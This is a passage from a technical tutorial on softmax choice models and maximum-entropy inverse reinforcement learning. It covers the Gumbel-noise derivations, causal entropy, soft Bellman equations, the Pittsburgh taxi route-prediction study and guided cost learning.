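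2. Option i has the largest Rᵢ + Xᵢ exactly when it has the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ. Dividing by vᵢ gives a waiting time for an event that happens vᵢ times per unit of time.
3. The probability that option i's event comes first is ∫ vᵢ exp(−vᵢy) × Π exp(−vⱼy) dy, where the product runs over the other options and the integral over all y from 0 upwards.
4. The exponentials combine into exp(−y Σ vⱼ), with the sum now over all options, and the integral is vᵢ / Σ vⱼ.

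If a person misjudges each option's reward by an independent error drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution and picks the option that seems best, the probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(Rᵢ), which is the softmax. Dividing every error by β gives exp(βRᵢ) instead. The standard deviation of the errors is then about 1.28/β, so a higher β means smaller errors. The proof goes back to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley in the 1960s. Economists associate the model with Daniel McFadden, who developed it in the 1970s for single choices.

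Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved a converse. Suppose that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that the difference between two errors has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function over the whole number line. Suppose also that people choose from sets of three options as well as from pairs. Then the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom only if the errors are Gumbel. McFadden had published a similar result in 1974 under an extra technical assumption. (Yellott conjectured that three-option choices would pin down the type of noise in all such models, and Yellott later disproved this with a counterexample, but the Gumbel result stands.)

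The uniqueness of the Gumbel distribution depends on these conditions. When people choose only between pairs, only the difference between the two errors affects the choice, and that difference has to follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel errors satisfy this requirement, but so do others, so no number of pairwise comparisons can establish that the noise is Gumbel. The known alternative has a formula that fills a page, and Yellott doubted that anyone would want to base a theory of choice on it. Uniqueness also fails if the errors aren't independent. If the person's mood adds the same random amount to every option, the errors are no longer Gumbel, but the choices don't change.

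One proposed explanation for why impressions have Gumbel errors, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Thompson and Singh in 1967, is that an impression is the strongest of many small stimuli. The maximum of many random quantities often tends towards a Gumbel distribution, whereas their average tends towards a normal one. Yellott gave a different reason. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably not depend on k. Among models with independent errors, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single error shifted up by log k, so all three drinks gain log k and the shift cancels.

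Normal noise fails this test. If coffee has a reward 1 higher than tea and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person offered one cup of each chooses coffee with probability 0.76. The probability rises to 0.80 with two cups of each and to about 0.95 with a hundred of each. But the example assumes that a person forms an independent impression of every identical cup, which is hard to accept.

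For pairs, the kind of noise matters little unless one option is much better than the other. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse option under each model, with the normal noise scaled so that the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.01.

| Difference in reward | Gumbel noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| 8 | 0.034% | 0.00013% |

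Ordinary data will rarely distinguish these models. For the driver who prefers A to B with probability 0.75 and B to C with probability 0.67, normal noise implies a probability of 0.865 for A over C, and Good's rule implies 0.857. Even if we knew the first two probabilities exactly, we would need about 7,000 comparisons of A with C before the gap reached two standard errors. The models differ much more on large mistakes. The probability of picking a trip that is worse by 8 is about 1 in 3,000 under Gumbel noise and 1 in 770,000 under normal noise, so a single such choice would change the estimated rewards much more under the normal model.

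Normally distributed noise also violates Luce's axiom. With errors of standard deviation 1, an option better by 1 beats the other with odds of 3.2 to 1. Adding a third option equal to the worse one raises the odds between the original two to 3.5 to 1.

### Costly information

Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for errors to follow an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. They derived the softmax by modeling a person who makes mistakes because finding out the truth takes effort.

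Suppose a driver does not know which of two roads is clearer this morning. The driver has prior beliefs about traffic and can investigate in any way before setting off, including asking about one road in detail and ignoring the other. Investigating carries a penalty of κ times the expected reduction in the entropy of the driver's beliefs, which is roughly a fixed penalty for each yes-or-no question. The driver maximises expected reward minus this penalty.

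It never pays to learn something that will not affect the choice. The cost therefore depends only on how closely the driver's choices track the actual rewards. Let qᵢ be the overall probability of choosing road i, averaged over all traffic conditions. When the rewards are Rᵢ, the best choice probabilities maximise

Σ pᵢRᵢ − κ D(p ‖ q),

where D is relative entropy. We have met this problem before, with q as the base distribution, and the solution is

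pᵢ = qᵢ exp(Rᵢ/κ) / Σ qⱼ exp(Rⱼ/κ).

The rationality coefficient is now 1/κ, where κ is the penalty per unit of information. If the options are interchangeable in the driver's prior beliefs, the qs are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary softmax.

Suppose that one road is better by 1, the driver has no idea which, and κ = 1. The driver will investigate enough to choose the better road 73% of the time. This raises the expected reward by 0.23 over a blind guess, with a penalty of 0.11 for the information. Finding out for certain would raise the expected reward by 0.5, but the penalty would be log 2, or 0.69, so the driver does better to risk a mistake. Multiplying all the rewards by 3 has the same effect on the driver's choices as dividing κ by 3, and the driver then chooses the better road 95% of the time.

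The driver's prior beliefs can mislead an observer. Suppose the driver knows that the main road is better by 1 on 68.5% of days and worse by 1 on the rest. The driver will take the main road on 90% of days, and will take the back street only 23% of the time on days when it is better. Someone who fitted an ordinary softmax to those days would infer that the main road was better by 1.2, when it was actually worse by 1.

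The derivation has limits. Matějka and McKay state that their results depend crucially on measuring information by entropy, much as the worst-case argument for maximum entropy depended on log loss. Their general formula can also violate Luce's axiom, because a new option can change what the driver investigates, and therefore the qs. Rawat and Rust point out that the model covers only a single decision. To extend it to a sequence, we would have to keep track of what the person has learned so far.

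### Settling for less than the best

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They suppose that a person's expected reward falls short of the maximum by ε, and they choose the highest-entropy distribution with this shortfall. This is the maximum-entropy problem again, with reward as the only feature. The solution gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βR), where the multiplier β falls as ε grows.

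In the commuter's network, where each stage on the back street costs 1 more than on the main road, β = log((2 − ε)/ε).

| Average shortfall ε | β | Probability of "main, main" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | −1.10 | 0.06 |

As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit and the driver always takes the best trip. Random choice would produce a shortfall of 1. With a larger shortfall, the driver does worse than chance and β is negative.

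Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and softmax choice are equivalent is too strong, because the derivation constrains only the average shortfall. A driver who accepted any trip with a return of at least −3 and rejected all others would never go "back, back", whereas the softmax always gives that trip some probability.

Maximum entropy also does not guarantee Luce's axiom unless β stays the same across menus. With all four trips available and ε = 0.5, the odds of "main, main" over "main, back" are 3 to 1. If roadworks leave only those two trips and the driver still tolerates an average shortfall of 0.5, each must have a probability of one half. Fixing the tolerance therefore does not keep the odds the same across menus, as fixing β would.

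Hamilton and colleagues note that in 1959, the year he published his axiom, Luce questioned whether maximum entropy applied to choice at all. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* cites a 2003 article by Luce on why psychologists made less use of information theory after its early successes. One difficulty was connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are for the person. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so an even choice between two pens has the same entropy as an even choice between two careers. The derivations above avoid this problem by including reward separately, as a constraint or as a payoff, but they don't explain why entropy should be the other ingredient.

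### The chooser or the observer

Luce's axiom and Good's condition constrain the choice probabilities but don't specify where the randomness comes from. Under Jaynes's principle, the probabilities describe the observer's ignorance. In the costly-information model, they describe the chooser, who really does make mistakes. The satisficing argument combines the two, since the shortfall is the chooser's, but the observer maximises entropy to fill in what the shortfall leaves undetermined.

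Gumbel noise can belong to either the person choosing or the observer. Thurstone treated noise as a disturbance in the person's own impressions. Rawat and Rust explain that in econometrics, the person knows every term and always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see part of the reward. On that account, if the errors average zero, the entropy of the choice equals the expected value of the unseen part for the option chosen. Much of the IRL literature instead treats the same entropy term as a direct preference for mixing one's actions, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would have such a preference.

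These readings fit the same choices but lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose the commuter takes the main road 73% of the time at the first stage, and the city is considering closing the back street. If the other 27% of choices are mistakes, the closure saves the commuter 0.27 on average. If the commuter had a good reason on those days that the observer missed, such as an errand on the back street, the commuter loses 0.31 on average. A commuter who likes variety would also lose 0.31.

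The meaning of β varies in the same way. It can stand for how precise a person's impressions are, how much the things an observer can see matter relative to the things the observer can't, or how easily the person can get information. Cundy and Filan, following Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, describe it as how much effort an agent that starts out indifferent can put into finding good actions. In every case, only the product of β and the reward affects the choice. A driver with β = 2 and rewards of −1 and −2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and rewards of −2 and −4, so calling someone "more rational" means little until we fix the units of reward.

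The interpretation of β matters most when the stakes change. If the rewards double while the noise or the penalty per unit of information stays the same, β also stays the same, and the probability of taking the main road at each stage rises from 0.73 to 0.88. If the driver instead tolerates a shortfall proportional to the stakes, β halves and the probability remains 0.73.

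## What changes when choices are made step by step in an uncertain world?

Drivers usually choose a trip one turn at a time. This made no difference to the predictions in the commuter's network, because both roads from home led to the same bridge and so to the same later choices. When different turns lead to different later choices, the predictions depend on how we score a turn.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this in 2008 with three equally good routes. Suppose a driver going from home to work can turn left or right. The right turn leads straight to work, and the left turn leads to a fork where both roads lead to work. All three routes have the same return, which we can set to zero.

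One natural rule is to score each turn by the return of the best trip that starts with it, then apply a softmax to those scores. Both turns score zero, so the driver takes each half the time. At the fork after the left turn, the driver is again equally likely to take either route. The right-hand route therefore has a probability of 50%, and the two left-hand routes have 25% each. The trajectory model gives equal probabilities to trips with equal returns, so each route has a probability of one third.

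Ramachandran and Amir used the step-by-step rule in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability for every possible reward function instead of picking one. The rule's weakness is that it splits probability separately at each junction, so routes that pass through many junctions end up with small shares. Researchers who label sequences, such as the words of a sentence, already knew this as the *label bias* problem.

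Label bias can make a worse route the most probable. If both left-hand routes are better than the right-hand one by 0.3, the step-by-step rule gives them 29% each and the right-hand route 43%. The right-hand route stays the most probable until the others are better by log 2, or about 0.69. The trajectory model gives the left-hand routes 36% each and the right-hand one 27%. The step-by-step predictions can also change with the direction of travel. If the three roads are equally good and meet only at work, the driver going home chooses among all three at a single junction, and each gets a third.

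On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, the step-by-step model's most probable routes shared 77.3% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 78.8% for the trajectory model. The real routes had an average log-probability of −7.91 under the step-by-step model and −6.85 under the trajectory model, which makes a typical real route nearly three times as probable under the trajectory model. Label bias may not explain the whole gap, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the trajectory model over a restricted class of reasonably good routes, which left it less probability to assign to strange ones.

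### Soft values

We can also compute the trajectory model one step at a time, using a different score. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(return) over every way of continuing from state s to the end of the trip. At the end nothing remains to be earned, so Z = 1. Every other continuation begins with some action a, which earns r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′. With deterministic dynamics, therefore,

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), where the sum runs over the actions a.

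Writing V(s) for log Z(s) turns this into the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

Richard Bellman's original equations for optimal planning have the same form, except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) instead of this log-sum-exp. V is the *soft value* of a state and Q the *soft Q* of an action. The trajectories that begin with action a make up a share exp(Q(s, a))/exp(V(s)) of the total, so

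π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

At the fork, both roads have a soft Q of 0, so the fork has a soft value of log(1 + 1) = log 2. At home, the left turn has a soft Q of log 2 and the right turn has a soft Q of 0, so the soft value is log(2 + 1) = log 3. The driver turns left with probability exp(log 2 − log 3) = 2/3 and then takes each road at the fork with probability 1/2, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

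The same agreement holds for any deterministic network. When we multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory, the soft value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving exp(R(τ) − V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the trajectory model with Z = exp(V(s₀)). For the commuter, the soft value is −0.69 at the bridge and −1.37 at home, and exp(−1.37) is 0.253, the partition function we found earlier by listing trips. With twenty such stages, we could compute the partition function from twenty soft values instead of listing over a million trips.

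The log 2 at the fork is an amount of entropy. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the soft value equals Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) for every action. Averaging over the actions gives

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the choice in state s. Applying this repeatedly shows that the soft value is expected future reward plus expected future action entropy. Both roads from the fork earn zero, so all of its soft value comes from the even choice between them. A clearly worse road adds little. If the second road were worse by 5, the fork's soft value would be only 0.007.

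### Routes that overlap

Predicting that the driver takes each route a third of the time is not always better. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) use much the same layout to argue for 50% on the right-hand route and 25% on each left-hand route. If the fork is a few metres from work, hardly anyone would regard the two left-hand routes as different, and we would expect the driver to split evenly between left and right. Debreu raised the same objection about near-duplicate options.

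The step-by-step rule happens to give the right answer here, but it would give the same answer if the fork were a few metres from home and the three routes barely overlapped. Neither rule's answer depends on how much the routes overlap.

Mai and colleagues multiply the entropy at each state by a factor μ(s). They estimate this factor together with the reward, using features such as how much the routes through that state overlap. If the factor is 1 at home and μ at the fork, the soft value of the fork is μ log 2. The driver turns left with probability 0.67 when μ = 1, 0.59 when μ = 0.5 and close to 0.50 when μ is near zero. In their tests on real taxi trips, this model reproduced the drivers' routes better than the standard one.

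### When luck counts as a choice

So far, each action has had only one possible result. Now suppose the driver can take a valley road with a sure return of 1, or a mountain road that returns 3 if the pass is clear and −3 if there is fog. Clear weather and fog are equally likely, and the driver can't find out which it is until they get there. The mountain road's expected return is 0, which is 1 less than the valley road's.

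In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probability of the chance events in it:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × Π P(s′|s, a), where the product runs over the steps of τ.

An action's probability is then proportional to the expected value of exp(return). For the valley road this is e¹ = 2.7. For the mountain road it is (e³ + e⁻³)/2 = 10.1, so the driver takes the mountain road 79% of the time.

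Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation. In their exact formula, chance settles the result of every possible action in advance. The formula applies the deterministic model to each possible set of results and then averages. In the example, the driver would take the mountain road 88% of the time when the pass is clear and 2% of the time in fog, or 45% overall. Only a driver who knew the weather beforehand could behave like that. The approximation also assumes that the partition function is the same for every set of results, but in the example it is 22.8 with a clear pass and 2.8 with fog. None of this affects the Pittsburgh results, because that road network was deterministic.

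Osa and colleagues locate the fault by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. The score of a trajectory becomes its return plus the logarithms of the probabilities of its chance events, as if the driver could choose good luck in exchange for a lower score. A clear pass lowers the score by log 2, or 0.69, so a return of 3 becomes a score of 2.31, which is still better than a sure return of 1. The formula gives the trajectory "mountain road, clear pass" a probability of 0.79, although no policy could make it more likely than 0.5.

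Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), which developed the remedy. A safe path takes two steps to a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If each reward is received only once and γ is below about 0.31, the formula makes the shortcut more probable than the safe path, even though the shortcut's expected return is −49.5.

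The bias towards risk grows with the stakes. For small gambles, weighting by exp(return) adds to an option's expected return about half the variance of its return, so a gamble of plus or minus 0.1 gains only 0.005, compared with 2.31 for the mountain road.

An observer who uses this formula will also misread cautious drivers. Suppose a driver takes the mountain road only 27% of the time, and the observer knows that road's two possible returns but not the value of the valley road. To explain why the driver so often refuses a gamble that looks attractive under the formula, the observer must conclude that the valley road is worth 3.3 instead of 1. If a third road with a sure return of 2 then opened, the observer would expect the driver to choose the valley road over it 79% of the time, when the true figure would be 27%.

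### Causal entropy

Part of the trouble lies in what we mean by the entropy of a trajectory. From a fixed starting state, it splits into two sums over the steps t:

H(τ) = Σ E[H(next state | state, action)] + Σ E[H(action | state)].

The entropy of a trajectory comes from both the agent's actions and the next states the environment produces. With deterministic dynamics, the next states add no entropy, which is why we could ignore the environment's part until now.

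In a random world, maximising expected return plus trajectory entropy rewards an agent for unpredictability that it did not create. Suppose we choose the policy that maximises this sum from among those a driver could really follow. The weather adds log 2 to the mountain road's score, raising it to 0.69, compared with 1 for the valley road, and the driver takes the mountain road 42% of the time. The weather would still add log 2 if fog and a clear pass led to the same return.

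Ziebart and colleagues introduced the principle of maximum causal entropy in 2010 for settings in which information arrives over time. *Causal entropy* keeps only the agent's part:

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The double bar means that each action is conditioned only on what the agent knows when it acts, whereas the ordinary conditional entropy H(A|S) conditions every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Suppose the driver tosses a coin to choose between the valley and mountain roads. Once we see the car in fog on the pass, we know which road the driver took, so the conditional entropy is 0. The causal entropy is log 2, because the choice was still open when the driver made it.

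The four ways of handling chance lead to very different predictions about the same driver.

| What determines the choice | Probability of the mountain road |
|---|---|
| Expected value of exp(return) | 79% |
| Exponentiated return, with the weather known in advance | 45% |
| Expected return plus trajectory entropy | 42% |
| Expected return plus causal entropy | 27% |

### Deriving the causal policy

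The new problem is to maximise causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's average features, with action probabilities that add up to 1 in every state. Gleave and Toyer solve it with Lagrange multipliers, as we did for whole trajectories. The multipliers θ on the features again act as reward weights, so that r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). Let ρ(s) be the probability of being in state s at a given step, and let m(s) be the multiplier that makes the action probabilities in that state add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

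ρ(s) × [r(s, a) + F(s, a) − log π(a|s) − 1] + m(s) = 0.

Here F(s, a) is the expected sum of all later rewards and all later values of −log π, given that the agent takes action a in state s.

1. Let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(s, a), and collect everything that doesn't depend on the action into V(s) = 1 − m(s)/ρ(s). The equation becomes log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
2. The probabilities exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) must add up to 1, so V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).
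3. In the next state, Q − log π equals V whichever action the agent takes there. F(s, a) is therefore the expected soft value of the next state, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

If later rewards are discounted, γ multiplies the expectation in the last step.

Gleave and Toyer caution that the original problem is not convex in general, so a zero derivative does not by itself prove that we have found a maximum. For fixed weights, we can check by working backwards from the last step. There, the best action probabilities maximise expected reward plus entropy, and the highest possible total is the log-sum-exp of the rewards for each action. Putting that value into the step before gives a problem of the same kind, and we can repeat this back to the first step.

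These are the earlier soft Bellman equations with V(s′) replaced by its average, E[V(s′)]. The 2008 approximation in effect uses log E[exp(V(s′))] instead. This is never smaller than the average, and it is larger whenever chance affects the soft value of the next state. For the mountain road, the average is 0 and the 2008 approximation gives 2.31.

In the commuter's network, floods force a driver who tries the first back street to return home one day in ten. The soft Q of trying that street is now −2 + 0.9 × V(bridge) + 0.1 × V(home). V(home) itself depends on this soft Q, so we have to solve for both together. The solution is V(home) = −1.39, and the commuter tries the back street 26% of the time, compared with 27% without floods.

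With discounting, such equations always have exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it. Without discounting, this can fail. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study large populations in which each member responds to the average behaviour of the rest and cares about long-run average reward. Soft values are then determined only up to an added constant, so the researchers modify the transition probabilities to recover a unique solution, under conditions on how thoroughly the process mixes.

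Chance also changes the formula for whole trajectories. The soft values along a trajectory no longer cancel exactly, because the driver may reach a better or worse state than expected. The product of the action probabilities is

exp(R(τ) − L(τ) − V(s₀)),

where L(τ) is the trajectory's luck, the sum over its steps of the soft value of the state reached minus the value expected. On the mountain road with a clear pass, the return is 3 and so is the luck. In fog both are −3. The difference is zero either way, so the weather that the driver happened to meet tells an observer nothing about why they chose the road.

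### What an action's probability measures

Reinforcement-learning researchers call Q(s, a) − V(s) the *advantage* of an action. In the causal model, the logarithm of an action's probability is exactly its soft advantage:

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If we know how often someone takes each action in a state, we know every soft advantage there without solving a planning problem. Some later methods train on this identity directly.

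An advantage differs from a reward because it includes what the action makes possible. The driver with three equally good routes turns left twice as often as right because two of the routes begin with a left turn, so the left turn's advantage is larger by log 2. The reward is the same on every route, but someone who read these log-probabilities as rewards would wrongly conclude that the driver enjoys turning left. To recover rewards, we have to subtract the soft values of the states that follow, which requires further assumptions.

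### The economists' derivation

The economist John Rust had reached the same equations in 1987 without maximising entropy. He wanted to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy almost always prescribes a single action in each state, but people in the same recorded state do different things. Likelihood methods cannot fit a model that gives some of their choices a probability of zero.

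Rust solved this by assuming that the observer's record is incomplete. In *dynamic discrete choice* models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the person knows the state s and a *preference shock* for each available action, but the observer never sees the shocks. The shock ε(a) might represent a traffic report about road a or an errand along it. The reward for taking action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), and the person always chooses the best action, taking the future into account.

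Two assumptions make the model solvable. First, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero. Second, the person receives a new set of shocks each period, and earlier shocks do not help predict them. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, excluding the current shock ε(a). The person picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

We have seen that the largest of k Gumbel errors behaves like a single error shifted up by log k. When the options have different values, the shift is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), by the same reasoning. Before seeing the shocks, then, a person in state s expects to get

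V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

and looking one step ahead gives Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. These are the soft Bellman equations, and the choice probabilities are again exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The log 2 at the fork is the value of being able to choose between the two roads later. A driver who turns left will learn something about each road and can take whichever looks better that day. The larger of the two shocks averages log 2, or about 0.69, so this flexibility makes the left turn worth 0.69 more. If the roads overlapped almost completely and had the same traffic, their shocks would be nearly identical, and the driver would gain almost nothing from the choice.

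When the person chooses action a, the shock to that action averages −log π(a|s), and averaging this over the person's choices in state s gives the entropy term. If they take an action 1% of the time, its shock averages 4.6 when they take it, so in this model people make rare choices because they have unusually strong reasons for them.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both assumptions are restrictive and made largely for computational convenience. If the shocks were normally distributed, V would have no simple formula. Drawing new shocks independently in every period is implausible when the hidden factor persists, as with roadworks that last a month.

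### Does anyone value entropy?

Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone prefers mixed actions for their own sake. Their objection is fair if the entropy term is meant to describe psychology, but much of the IRL literature can answer that it isn't. In Jaynes's argument, entropy measures the forecaster's uncertainty, and the demonstrator need not care about it. Designers can also deliberately give a machine a preference for entropy. In *soft Q-learning*, a reinforcement-learning method from 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues added entropy to the reward so that the algorithm would keep trying every action while it learned.

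Mistakes are harder to fit into the equations because the soft value counts future randomness as a benefit, and a driver has no reason to expect a benefit from future mistakes. Gleave and Toyer, however, say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes.

Suppose a driver can turn left or right from home. Each turn leads to a single road to work, and the two roads are equally good, so the driver turns left half the time. The city opens a second road to work from the left-hand fork, worse than the first by 1. If the driver's choices follow a softmax at each junction, the effect on how often the driver turns left depends on where the randomness comes from.

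| Source of the randomness | Value of the left turn | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasons, or a liking for variety | 0.31 | 58% |
| Mistakes that the driver does not foresee | 0 | 50% |
| Mistakes that the driver foresees | −0.27 | 43% |

Drivers with hidden reasons turn left more often, because the new road will sometimes suit them, while drivers who know they sometimes take the wrong road turn left less often, to avoid the temptation. The step-by-step rule from the start of this section describes drivers who make mistakes at each junction but plan as if they never will. If people are like that, the rule's prediction of 50, 25 and 25% is right, and correcting the label bias would make the model worse.

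Only more detailed observation could distinguish hidden reasons from a liking for variety. If the observer obtained the traffic reports the driver had been using, the choices would become more predictable for a driver with hidden reasons but stay random for one who likes variety.

The distinction matters when building a machine to imitate the driver. Suppose the machine turns left two-thirds of the time and tosses a coin at the fork. It matches the driver's average features exactly, so by Abbeel and Ng's argument it earns the same reward from them. But if the driver was responding to traffic that the machine can't see, the driver gained an average of 0.69 by choosing well at the fork, while the machine gains nothing by tossing a coin.

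## How is a reward fitted to demonstrations in practice?

Reward weights are improved by following the gradient of the likelihood, which is the demonstrator's average features minus the features the model expects. The demonstrator's average takes one pass through the data, but the model's expectation is an average over every trajectory the demonstrator could have followed, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 possible trajectories of ten steps and about 10³⁰ of a hundred steps. The partition function Z is a sum over the same trajectories, and *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) calls it the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy IRL.

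### The forward-backward algorithm

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing trips by calculating Z one junction at a time. The logarithm of the Z at each junction is the soft value described earlier.

Suppose a driver can turn right from home and take a 3 km road to work, or turn left and drive 1 km to a fork, where a 1 km road and a 2 km road both lead to work. The only feature is distance, the driver's trips average 2.2 km, and the current weight is −1 per kilometre. One round of the algorithm goes as follows.

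1. *Backward pass.* Set Z = 1 at work and 0 everywhere else. Then repeatedly set each other state's Z to the sum, over its actions, of exp(reward) times the Z of the next state. The fork gets e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.503. At home, the left turn contributes e⁻¹ × 0.503 = 0.185 and the right turn e⁻³ = 0.050, so Z is 0.235.
2. *Local action probabilities.* Divide each action's contribution by the state's total. The driver turns left with probability 0.79 and, at the fork, takes the 1 km road with probability 0.73.
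3. *Forward pass.* Start with one visit to home and pass it along in these proportions. The fork gets 0.79 visits, the 1 km road 0.58, and the 2 km road and the right-hand road 0.21 each.
4. *Gradient step.* Multiply the expected uses of each road by its length and add them up. The model expects 2.42 km, so the gradient is 2.2 − 2.42 = −0.22. A step of that size changes the weight to −1.22, and the next round begins.

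The rounds converge on −2.08, where the model matches the average by giving the 2 km route a probability of 0.8. Each sweep through the network takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of how many trips those actions can form.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, replaced the forward pass with a second set of sums. Let Z′(s) be the total weight of all ways to get from home to s. The expected number of times the driver takes action a from s to s′ is then

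Z′(s) × exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′) / Z(home).

For the 2 km road from the fork, this is e⁻¹ × e⁻² × 1/0.235 = 0.21, as before.

Each destination needs its own backward pass, because Z is set to 1 at the destination. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the reward weights are the same for every destination, so all the trips help to fit them. They also updated the weights by multiplication instead of addition. This keeps each weight's sign the same, so a penalty can shrink towards zero but can't turn into a reward.

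### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn what else drivers care about. They gave GPS loggers to 25 Pittsburgh Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years, and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks.

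The researchers matched the cabs' location readings to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips, ending a trip whenever a cab stood still for long enough. They discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end, using 22 features of the path.

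| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Step-by-step rule, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Step-by-step rule, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant at the 1% level on every measure. The step-by-step rule, despite its label bias, achieves about three quarters of the maximum-entropy model's improvement over fastest-route prediction, so most of the benefit comes from learning the drivers' preferences by either method. The paper is inconsistent about whether the log-probabilities refer to training trips or withheld ones, but the two figures should be close because the model has only 22 features.

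*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, reports of accidents and congestion, and a separate weight for each road segment. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, and for 61.0% of trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one. Part of this gain may come from training on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. At junctions with more than one option, the model predicted the next turn correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on the driver's recent roads.

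The same partition functions can help predict a driver's destination. If a driver has travelled from A to B, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a destination proportional to its prior probability multiplied by Z(B to destination)/Z(A to destination). The ratio is large when going to B was a sensible way to start a trip to that destination. With 20% of a trip observed, the average error was 5.8 km, compared with 7.3 km for the best alternative method.

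### Estimating the sum from samples

The backward pass needs a list of states and a model of what each action does. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 continuous variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Allowing ten values for each variable gives 10¹⁴ states. The engineer may also have no good model of what happens when the arm touches something.

Finn and colleagues estimated Z from trajectories that the robot actually tried. If q(τ) is the probability with which their sampling method produces trajectory τ, then

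Z = Σ q(τ) × exp(R(τ))/q(τ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ),

where the first sum runs over all trajectories and the second over M samples. This is *importance sampling*: dividing by q corrects for the trajectories that the method produces too often. Writing wⱼ for exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ), the gradient becomes

∇ℓ(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇R(τᵢ) − Σ wⱼ∇R(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ,

with N demonstrations τᵢ in the first term. The reward can be a neural network.

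The estimate is more accurate the closer q is to being proportional to exp(R). If q is exactly proportional, every weight equals Z, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Suppose instead that the commuter's network has twenty stages, that each back street has a reward 1 lower than the main road, and that we sample trips by tossing a coin at each stage. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 such trips give an estimate about as accurate as 21 trips drawn from the model itself would. With a hundred stages, it takes about 250 million coin-toss trips to match one trip drawn from the model.

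The ideal q depends on the reward, which is what we are trying to find. *Guided cost learning* therefore improves both together. In each round:

1. The robot makes a few attempts with its current controller.
2. The algorithm updates the reward, using all the attempts so far.
3. A reinforcement-learning step improves the controller under the new reward, with a bonus for entropy.

The controller thus moves towards the ideal q, and the algorithm never has to solve the whole planning problem between updates. When batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to include the demonstrations among the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the reward network could raise the demonstrations' reward without limit, because the estimate of Z would not rise with it.

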